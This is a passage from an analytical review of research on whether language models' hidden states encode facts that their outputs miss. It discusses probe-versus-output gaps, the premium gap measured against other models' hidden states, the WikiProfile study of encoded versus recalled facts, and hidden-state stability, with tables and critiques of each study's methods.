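
P(True) increases with the margin, so both give the same K unless rounding creates ties. The probe has a higher K than P(True), so it also has a higher K than this margin.

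The claim about output scores is therefore well supported for one kind of gap, the one between a probe and a model's yes-or-no answers. Villuri and colleagues tested it with models of up to 8 billion parameters, on English logic and maze problems. The prompts for these problems contain all the necessary information, unlike closed-book questions, which require the model to recall a fact.

The output scores also depend on what the prompt asks, so they can lack information for one question that they contain for another. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models and asked whether a certain object was present. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that affected the answer, while the hidden states contained nearly everything about the scene.

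Label bias can still affect K when researchers score candidates by answer probability, because each answer has its own bias. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured common words, choosing the category "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a test with equal numbers of each. Correcting for this bias changes answers' scores by different amounts, so it can change their order. On LAMA's factual questions, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 23.5 to 30.1 percent with no examples in the prompt, but made almost no difference with four or eight. Gekhman and colleagues did not test a score corrected in this way, which would narrow their gap only if it beat P(True), their best external score.

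The lack of a baseline that uses only the text of the answers, mentioned earlier, is a more serious concern. Comparing different answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for differences in the form of the answers.

Part of the gap could also arise because the probe was trained and P(True) was not. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this imbalance in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two older models. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the probes were than the models' outputs.

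| Test | What the method must do | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| CREAK | judge a statement true or false | 12.4 | 20.6 |
| SciQ | prefer the right answer to one wrong answer | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The models' outputs were only about 50 to 51 percent accurate on CREAK. This is what we would expect from a misplaced threshold, though Liu and colleagues did not try moving the threshold. The SciQ test is closer to K because it compares two answers to the same question. The probes' advantage was much smaller on SciQ, but a misplaced threshold cannot explain it.

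Training can make a model's outputs more accurate than a probe. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its outputs became 6.9 points more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK. On BoolQ, the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate. Fine-tuning may have taught the model new facts, so this comparison has its own bias.

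## Another model's hidden states as the baseline

Probes can often predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before it has written anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found this in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and its probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions. Hidden states may therefore show what a model knows, but a probe could also succeed by recognising hard questions, which tend to be hard for every model.

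One way to tell the difference is to train the same kind of probe on another model. Llama has no access to what Gemma has stored. If a probe on Llama's hidden states predicts Gemma's correct answers as well as a probe on Gemma's own, the signal is probably about the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach and colleagues call the difference between the two the premium gap:

premium gap = AUC of the probe on the model's own hidden states − AUC of the best outside probe

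An outside probe reads a different model's hidden states, but its training labels still record whether the target model answered correctly.

### Shortcuts in the question

Several earlier studies suggested that the gap would be small. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three ways to predict a model's success without knowing anything about its memory. A model may be better at science than at history, so a question's topic helps predict whether the answer will be right. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones. Some datasets list only one of several right answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, so good answers to certain types of question regularly count as wrong.

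To measure the combined effect, they used a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into a vector summarising its meaning. It has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts. They trained a classifier on its vectors to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, and compared this classifier with a probe on Llama's own hidden states. The table gives the AUC for both. "New domains" means the test questions covered subjects absent from the training data.

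| Questions | Sentence encoder | Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short answers) | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 |

On ParaRel, the encoder came within about 0.06 of the probe, so most of the probe's success required no information about Llama. Both did much worse on new domains, but the gap between them grew to 0.13. On Explain, the gap shrank from 0.15 to 0.07. Seo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. Some of it may instead arise because a model with 8 billion parameters represents questions better than a tiny encoder does, so it would help to use outside models of similar size.

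*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from the question alone whether a model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Neither model predicted its own correctness better than the other did. The paper highlights accuracies of 77.6 percent for Llama and 78.2 percent for Qwen, but these are weak evidence. Llama answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would be about as accurate.

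Their other main result is more convincing. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight models, and it predicted Llama3.1-8B's correct answers with an AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama's record. The general version had eight times as many training examples, but the other models' records could hardly have helped if the signs of a correct answer were specific to Llama.

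Both versions were given Llama's answers, however, and a predictor that is given an answer can check it against its own knowledge. This probably explains why Qwen, which knows more of the material, judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) similarly found that a model reading another model's text could locate the start of a false passage at least as well as the model that wrote it, even when the reader was smaller. These results don't show whether the writer's hidden states contained the right answer.

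Cheang and colleagues compared their probes with a much simpler predictor, the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. On errors that did not depend on the subject, popularity alone reached an AUC of 0.87 for a Llama model, close to the best probe's 0.93. On association errors, popularity was no better than chance (0.48), while the best probe reached 0.69. Ashuach and colleagues therefore overstate the finding when they describe the hidden states behind association errors as indistinguishable from those behind correct answers.

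Hidden states may represent difficulty for people more clearly than difficulty for the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probe predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the difficulty of questions for people, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

### Three models of similar size

Ashuach and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each as both a target and an outside model. They also used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns text into vectors, as an outside model. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka, and the mathematics problems came from MATH and GSM1K. HotpotQA normally comes with documents, but the researchers left them out so that models had to answer from memory.

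Each model answered with greedy decoding. The linear probes used only the hidden state at the last token of the question, which came before any answer. The researchers trained a probe at every fifth layer and averaged the AUCs over those layers.

On the full test sets, the advantage largely disappeared. Llama's and Qwen's own probes did about as well as the best outside probes on factual questions, and no model had an advantage in mathematics. Gemma's own probe was slightly ahead on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states also gave the best results in seven of the nine combinations of target model and factual dataset, although Gemma was the target in only three. This suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general, rather than that it has special information about itself.

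### How agreement can hide a private signal

An outside probe might also succeed because the models tend to get the same questions right. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. A probe that perfectly predicted Llama's success would therefore be right about Gemma's on roughly 80 percent of factual questions, even if it used only information about what Llama knows.

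The table below uses invented data to show how this can hide a real difference. The two models agree on the first eight questions and disagree on the last two. Both probes predict whether the target is right.

| Question | Target model | Other model | Target's own probe | Outside probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | right | right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | right | 0.7 | 0.8 |
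| 4 | right | right | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | right | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | wrong | right | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The target is right on five questions and wrong on five, which gives 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each probe ranks 24 of them correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.96 and the premium gap is zero. The own probe wrongly ranks question 5 above question 4. The outside probe wrongly ranks question 10 above question 9, because its scores follow the other model's success. On questions 9 and 10 alone, the own probe has an AUC of 1 and the outside probe 0.

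Ashuach and colleagues therefore measured the gap again on the disagreement subset, which contains only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. For TriviaQA, this left between 1,588 and 2,320 of 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models.

They trained the probes on all kinds of questions and used this subset only for testing. Within the subset, the target model is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so an outside probe retrained on it could learn to predict its own model's success and invert that prediction.

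### An advantage on factual questions

On the disagreement subsets, the model's own probe beat the outside probes in all nine factual combinations, and each difference was statistically significant. The researchers describe the advantage as about 5 percent, measured as a share of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. If the outside probe has an AUC of 0.50, a 5 percent advantage gives the model's own probe an AUC of 0.525.

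They then made the test harder by adding a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the outside models. The table shows the resulting premium gaps in AUC.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.012 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
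| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | 0.015 | −0.007 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.016 |

All nine gaps on disagreements are still positive, but those for Gemma and Qwen2.5 on Mintaka are no longer significant. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which outside models the researchers include. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, who argue that a model has privileged access to itself only if it beats every outside method that needs the same amount of computation or less.

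The gap was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15. This fits the idea that the gap comes from recalling facts, since early layers mostly process the wording of the question. Much of the overall signal still came from familiar names. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the target's hidden states kept about three quarters of their above-chance AUC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and 54 percent on Mintaka.

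In mathematics, no advantage appeared even on disagreements, and outside probes often did better. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem determines its difficulty, and that any model can detect this structure. Another possible reason is that the probe was applied to the question before the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working, so whether an answer was right may have depended on steps the model had not yet taken.

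### Is the disagreement subset a fair test?

The outside probe is at a disadvantage on the disagreement subset. During training, it learns to treat signs that its own model knows the answer as evidence that the target does too, because the two models usually succeed together. On disagreements, the target is wrong whenever the other model is right, so the same signs lead to the wrong prediction. Suppose the target's own probe had given questions 9 and 10 the same score of 0.5. Its AUC on the pair would be 0.5, because it couldn't distinguish the question the target gets right from the one it gets wrong. The outside probe's AUC would still be 0, so the premium gap would be 0.5 even without any private signal in the target's hidden states.

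The published figures suggest that this matters. On TriviaQA, Llama's own probe beat the outside probe by 0.018, which closed 3.5 percent of the outside probe's distance to a perfect score. This implies AUCs of about 0.49 for the outside probe and 0.50 for Llama's own, so Llama's probe was ahead but only at chance level. By the same calculation, the average AUCs of the models' own probes ranged from about 0.50 to 0.57 across the nine combinations. At the best layers they ranged from about 0.53 to 0.59, so the hidden states do seem to contain a little information about the model's own success.

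Disagreements are also unusually hard to predict, since they tend to involve facts that the models narrowly get right or narrowly get wrong. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this difficulty does not explain the gap, because it should hurt both probes equally, whereas the outside probes got much worse and the models' own probes kept an advantage. But the models' own probes also got much worse. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the AUC fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 for its own probe and from about 0.73 to 0.50 for the best outside probe.

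A fairer test could balance the training and test data so that the other model is right equally often whether the target is right or wrong. The other model's correctness would then not help predict the target's. Researchers could also use conditional probing, described earlier, to measure how much adding the target's hidden states improves a probe trained on the other model's. They would not have to discard the questions on which the models agree.

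Controlling for difficulty can also change how detection methods rank. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) tested 12 ways to detect when a model marks the wrong object in an image. A supervised linear probe ranked second on the ordinary measure but eighth when the comparison held item difficulty fixed.

Even a fair premium gap might not measure knowledge. The grader marked a factual answer correct if an accepted name appeared in the first 32 tokens. A model that tends to begin with a long introduction could be marked wrong on a fact it knows, and its own hidden states might reveal that habit better than another model's.

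### Predicting success and ranking answers

Predicting from the question whether a model will answer correctly is also a weaker ability than finding the right answer. A probe that reads only the question gives every candidate answer the same score, so its K on the Volvo question would be zero. At most, it could correctly predict that Gemma will get the question wrong. The results of *Masked by Consensus* therefore neither confirm nor contradict those of *Inside-Out*, whose probe scored each answer separately.

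Researchers could also give the candidate answers to an outside probe, but the result would be harder to interpret. A probe on Llama's hidden states might rank "Volvo Buses" first because Llama has stored the name of the bus's manufacturer. If Gemma has stored the same fact, the premium gap could be zero.

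## Stored but not recalled: profiling facts in frontier models

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which companies do not provide for their strongest commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues therefore measured stored knowledge from the models' answers alone. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it in its original Wikipedia passage, and as known if the model could answer questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Part of this gap arises because the test for knowing a fact is much stricter than the test for storing it.

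### Two tests for the same fact

One of the paper's examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. In the source text the band comes first and the club second, so Oasis is the subject and the Boardwalk is the object. To test whether a model encodes this fact, the researchers give it the passage up to the point just before the club's name, in one of two forms:

- Completion: the passage breaks off and the model continues it.
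- Contextual question: a question about where Oasis played their first gig replaces the unfinished last sentence.

They added the question because a model trained for chat may continue a sentence in some other reasonable way.

To test whether the model knows the fact, researchers ask it four questions without showing it the passage. Two are direct questions about where Oasis played their first gig, one worded much like Wikipedia and one in everyday language. The other two are reverse questions about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, again in both styles.

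The model answers every item eight times at temperature 1, and a grader labels each answer. Partly correct answers and replies that the grader cannot judge, such as refusals, do not count:

grade = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

encoded = a grade above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks

known = a grade above 0.5 on all four questions

Suppose a model completes the passage correctly seven times out of eight and gets both direct questions right every time, but names Oasis in only three of its eight answers to one reverse question. It encodes the fact but does not know it. The researchers then repeat the four questions with reasoning switched on, which they call thinking. They never allow reasoning in the passage tasks, because the model might work out an answer it had not stored. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

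| Profile | Encoded? | Known without reasoning? | Known with reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

Facts that a model knew without reasoning but did not encode made up at most about 0.5 percent of the facts for any model, so the researchers left them out.

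### The benchmark and the results

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro selected 33,709 candidates from the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and rejected nearly two thirds of them, for example because the answer was easy to guess or could change over time. The researchers kept 5,000 of the rest and had the model write questions about them. They dropped a fact if a web search turned up more than one possible answer to any of its questions. Finally, they manually checked the 237 facts that had at least one question four of the strongest models all failed, and removed 43.

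The researchers tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google, including several of the strongest available at the time, and collected about 4.5 million answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers, and GPT-5 gave the same label on 98.2 percent of a sample of 4,160. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
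|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The paper says in one place that the best models encode but cannot directly recall 25 to 33 percent of facts, and in another that the share is 26 to 34 percent. The table supports the second range, since adding the recall failures to the facts recalled only with thinking gives 25.8 percent for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.7 percent for GPT-5. With thinking, the share of encoded facts that the models cannot recall falls to 11 to 12 percent of all facts.

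In the Gemma 3 family, both encoding and recall improved greatly with size. Direct recall rose from about 6 percent of the facts a model encoded at 1 billion parameters to 24 percent at 4 billion, 37 percent at 12 billion and 47 percent at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger increases what it encodes but does not necessarily improve its recall. They point out that recall failures rose from 13 percent of all facts in the smallest model to about 32 percent in the two largest. But the smallest model had fewer recall failures because it encoded so few facts.

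### How much of the gap comes from the criteria

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. These criteria would produce a gap between encoded and known facts even if the passage made no difference. The table shows the results expected if a model had the same chance of passing every item, independently of the others.

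| Chance of passing each item | Passes either of two | Passes all four | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.0% | 41.0% | 55.0 |
| 90% | 99.0% | 65.6% | 33.4 |
| 95% | 99.8% | 81.5% | 18.3 |

The 90 percent row is close to GPT-5's measured results. GPT-5 encoded 95.3 percent of the facts and knew 61.8 percent without reasoning, a gap of 33.5 points. The similarity doesn't prove that the criteria produced the whole gap, because answers about the same fact are not fully independent. If a model always either passed every item about a fact or failed every one, the two criteria would give the same result.

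Of the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent, both reverse questions for 74 percent, and all four for about 65 percent. The last figure is close to the 61 percent expected if failures in the two directions were unrelated, so the reverse questions were almost a separate test.

Both passage tasks in the encoding test require the model to give the object, as do the direct questions, so the direct questions are the fairer comparison. Dropping the reverse questions lowers the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 fails to recall from about 35 percent to 17 percent. About half of the reported gap therefore depends on requiring the model to answer in a direction that the encoding test doesn't cover.

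The criteria behind the remaining 17 percent are still unequal, because a fact counts as encoded if GPT-5 passes either of two passage tasks, but the model must answer both direct questions correctly to pass the direct test. If one correct direct answer were enough, at least 82.9 percent of the encoded facts would pass, and possibly all of them. With fully matched criteria, GPT-5's gap is therefore between 0 and 17 percent of the facts it encodes. It is probably nearer 17 percent, since the two questions are worded similarly and a model is likely to fail both on the same facts.

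The paper's check on wording cannot settle this. The researchers compared the close and everyday wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. The wordings are therefore about equally hard on average, but a model can still miss different facts with each one.

The researchers also varied the pass mark. Even when every gradable answer to a task had to be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so narrow passes do not explain the high encoding rates. But a higher pass mark also makes the four-question requirement harder to meet, and it does not remove the difference between "either" and "all".

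Flawed questions also affect the two criteria differently. One ambiguous question is enough to make a fact count as unknown, but a flawed passage task matters only if the model also fails the other passage task. The researchers found only three such errors among 50 facts that three of four strong models had answered incorrectly.

### Clues in the passage

The passages have a median length of 100 words, so they may help a model guess as well as remember. One passage, about the Scottish band Love and Money, gives the year and city in which the band formed and names three founding members, all formerly of the group Friends Again. It ends just before the name of the fourth founder, the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question mentions Friends Again but does not name the three members.

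Two of those members, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, are wrong options in the multiple-choice version of the question. A model that only loosely associates Grant with the band might give his name when asked directly. The passage rules Grant out, which makes Paterson easier to recall even if the model's memory of him is no stronger.

The researchers tried to remove facts that a model could guess from the passage, but their filter allowed some strong hints. In one example from the filter's instructions, the passage describes how the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an unnamed event. The answer is the first modern Olympics. The researchers accepted this as a suitable test, although they acknowledged in the instructions that the location hints at the Olympic Games.

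Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3 percent of the facts, so most passages do not reveal the answer to a weak model. But a stronger model can use the same clues better, so this result does not show how often GPT-5 guessed. Passages about events after a model's training data ends would be a better control, because the model could complete them only by guessing. WikiProfile includes at least one such question for older models, about a fossil lent to a museum in December 2024.

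A model could also complete a passage because it has memorised the wording. The researchers accept this and call their approach "encoding-via-memorization". But a model that has learned which words follow "along with bassist" on one page may not connect Paterson with the band anywhere else. Calling this a stored fact that the model fails to recall assumes that completing memorised text and answering ordinary questions draw on the same knowledge. Elhelo and colleagues found that facts learned on one task often fail to appear on others, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

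### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues also argue that models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. They compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The table shows Gemini-3-Pro's results in percent.

| | Popular pages | Obscure pages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |

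The gap was much larger for recall than for encoding in all 13 models except the three smallest Gemmas. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the obscure facts, so few of its errors on them come from facts it could not complete in the passage.

The comparison between the two gaps is weaker evidence, because the criteria again make this result more likely. Suppose a model independently passes each item 96 percent of the time for popular facts and 89 percent for obscure ones. It would pass all four questions for 85 percent of the popular facts and 63 percent of the obscure ones, much as Gemini-3-Pro did. It would pass at least one of the two passage tasks for 99.8 percent of the popular facts and 98.8 percent of the obscure ones. A seven-point difference per item would therefore produce a gap of 22 points in recall and one point in encoding.

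Popularity is still strongly related to what Gemini-3-Pro encodes, although encoding failures are now uncommon. The model failed to encode 5.5 percent of obscure facts and 0.5 percent of popular ones, a ratio of 11 to 1. Its recall failure rates were 36.7 percent for obscure facts and 15.4 percent for popular ones, a ratio of only 2.4 to 1.

### Reverse questions

Earlier research found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot name A when asked about B, a problem known as the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to write the answer. Larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50 percent of the facts they did not know.

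When the models could instead choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

Multiple-choice results do not show that the models have stored the reverse connection, because the options supply the name that the model failed to produce. Asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, a model can choose "Love and Money" by recalling that the band's bassist was Paterson. This uses only the connection from the band to the bassist, which is the direction in the source text. The question also rules out one of the wrong options, "Friends Again". The result shows only that the models have information that helps them recognise the answer, much as a high P(True) does.

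A reverse version of the passage test would be more direct evidence, but the researchers did not create one because the passage often contains the answer, which is frequently the title of the page. Since the passage tasks and the direct questions share the same answer, the researchers checked whether selecting encoded facts had biased the comparison. Reverse questions remained harder across all facts and among answers of the same type, such as people or places.

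### What reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. For GPT-5, it recovered 64 percent (21.5 of 33.7 percentage points). Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 points on obscure facts and 11.3 on popular ones, while GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. With thinking, GPT-5 failed the direct questions for only about 5 percent of the facts it encoded.

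The paper says in some places that reasoning recovers 5 to 15 percent of the facts a model did not encode, and in others that it recovers 5 to 20 percent. The wider range is more accurate, since the shares calculated from the profiles are about 4 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 19 percent for GPT-5-mini. Some of these figures are based on very few facts. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, failed to encode only about 40, and reasoning recovered about six of them.

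Reasoning recovers more encoded facts than other facts, and the researchers take this as evidence that it helps models recall what they have stored, as Gekhman and colleagues argued from their experiments with reasoning traces. But models usually do better on encoded facts to begin with. A model may already pass three of the four questions about an encoded fact and need to improve on only one. It has usually done much worse on a fact that it could not produce even with the passage. Reasoning would therefore recover more encoded facts even if it worked by some other means, such as better guessing.

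Chance could add to the difference. A model that answers a question correctly half the time has a 36 percent chance of getting at least five of eight answers right, so some facts would move from unknown to known in a second test even without reasoning. Such borderline facts are probably more common among those the model encodes. Repeating the test without reasoning would show how many recoveries to expect from chance. The profiles also don't count losses, because a fact that the model recalls directly keeps that label even if reasoning makes the answer wrong.

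Better evidence comes from how consistently the models answered. For each question, the researchers estimated whether a model would probably be right in at least a given share of eight attempts. Reasoning increased how many questions models would get right at least once. In six models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, it also increased how many they would get right nearly every time. More varied answers could explain only the first increase.

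When only prompted to reason step by step, the three larger Gemma models got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently. More varied answers may explain much of that gain. GPT-4.1, prompted the same way, improved slightly on both measures. These models differ in size and training, so the results don't show that training to reason caused the differences in improvement.

### Whether internal support is stable

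Requiring correct answers to several forms of a question tests whether a model's behaviour is stable. Shi and colleagues looked for a matching stability in hidden states. Their benchmark has 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems, with 76,766 questions that vary the wording, format, surrounding context or language. They tested 16 open models from four families.

For each question, they took the hidden state just before the model began to answer and compared it with the state for the original question. Switching to another language, for example, moves the states for all facts in a similar way, so they first removed the part of the change that the facts had in common. This accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the squared change. They then divided the rest by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type:

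drift = remaining distance from the original state ÷ typical distance between two facts

stability = 1 ÷ (1 + drift)

The score is based on the median drift over the four kinds of variation, averaged over the last quarter of the layers. A score of 1 means no drift, and 0.5 means that changing the question moved the state by the typical distance between two facts.

On factual questions, nine of the 16 models had an average score below 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.407 but still answered 81.4 percent of the varied questions correctly. A model can therefore show a large drift and still retain the fact. The hidden state must also contain a lot of information about the question that has little effect on the answer.

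Within a model, stability was related to later accuracy, as the earlier figures for Qwen2.5-7B show, but it added little to predictions based on the model's output. When the researchers added their stability score to the output features they used to predict failures on new forms of a question, the AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.717 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.599 to 0.610 for Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a second score, which measures whether facts of the same type keep the same arrangement relative to one another, raised the AUC further, to 0.733 and 0.615. Every fact of a given type receives the same second score, so this score may partly reflect which types of question are harder.

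They also tested whether the hidden states affect the answers. When they replaced the state for a varied question with the state for the original question in the last quarter of the layers, the model recovered the right answer 87 percent of the time. Using the state for a different fact of the same type worked only 7 percent of the time. This shows that the late states contain information about the particular answer. But these states come just before the model writes its first token and may contain an answer the model has already chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that the fact itself is stored in a stable form.

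A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer can have a high stability score, so the score does not measure truth. It also does not rank models reliably. When Shi and colleagues used the hidden states directly, without first converting them to a common space, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original. Larger models were not always more stable. Qwen2.5-32B had higher factual accuracy than Qwen2.5-14B (86.6 versus 82.5 percent) but lower stability (0.394 versus 0.445).

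Both studies included Gemma 3 models of the same four sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, average stability on facts rose only from 0.49 to 0.59, while the share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly in WikiProfile rose from about 6 to 47 percent. The two studies used different facts, but the comparison suggests that stability in this sense explains little of the improvement in recall. A better test would measure stability on the WikiProfile facts and check whether hidden states are less stable for facts that Gemma encodes but does not recall than for facts it recalls.
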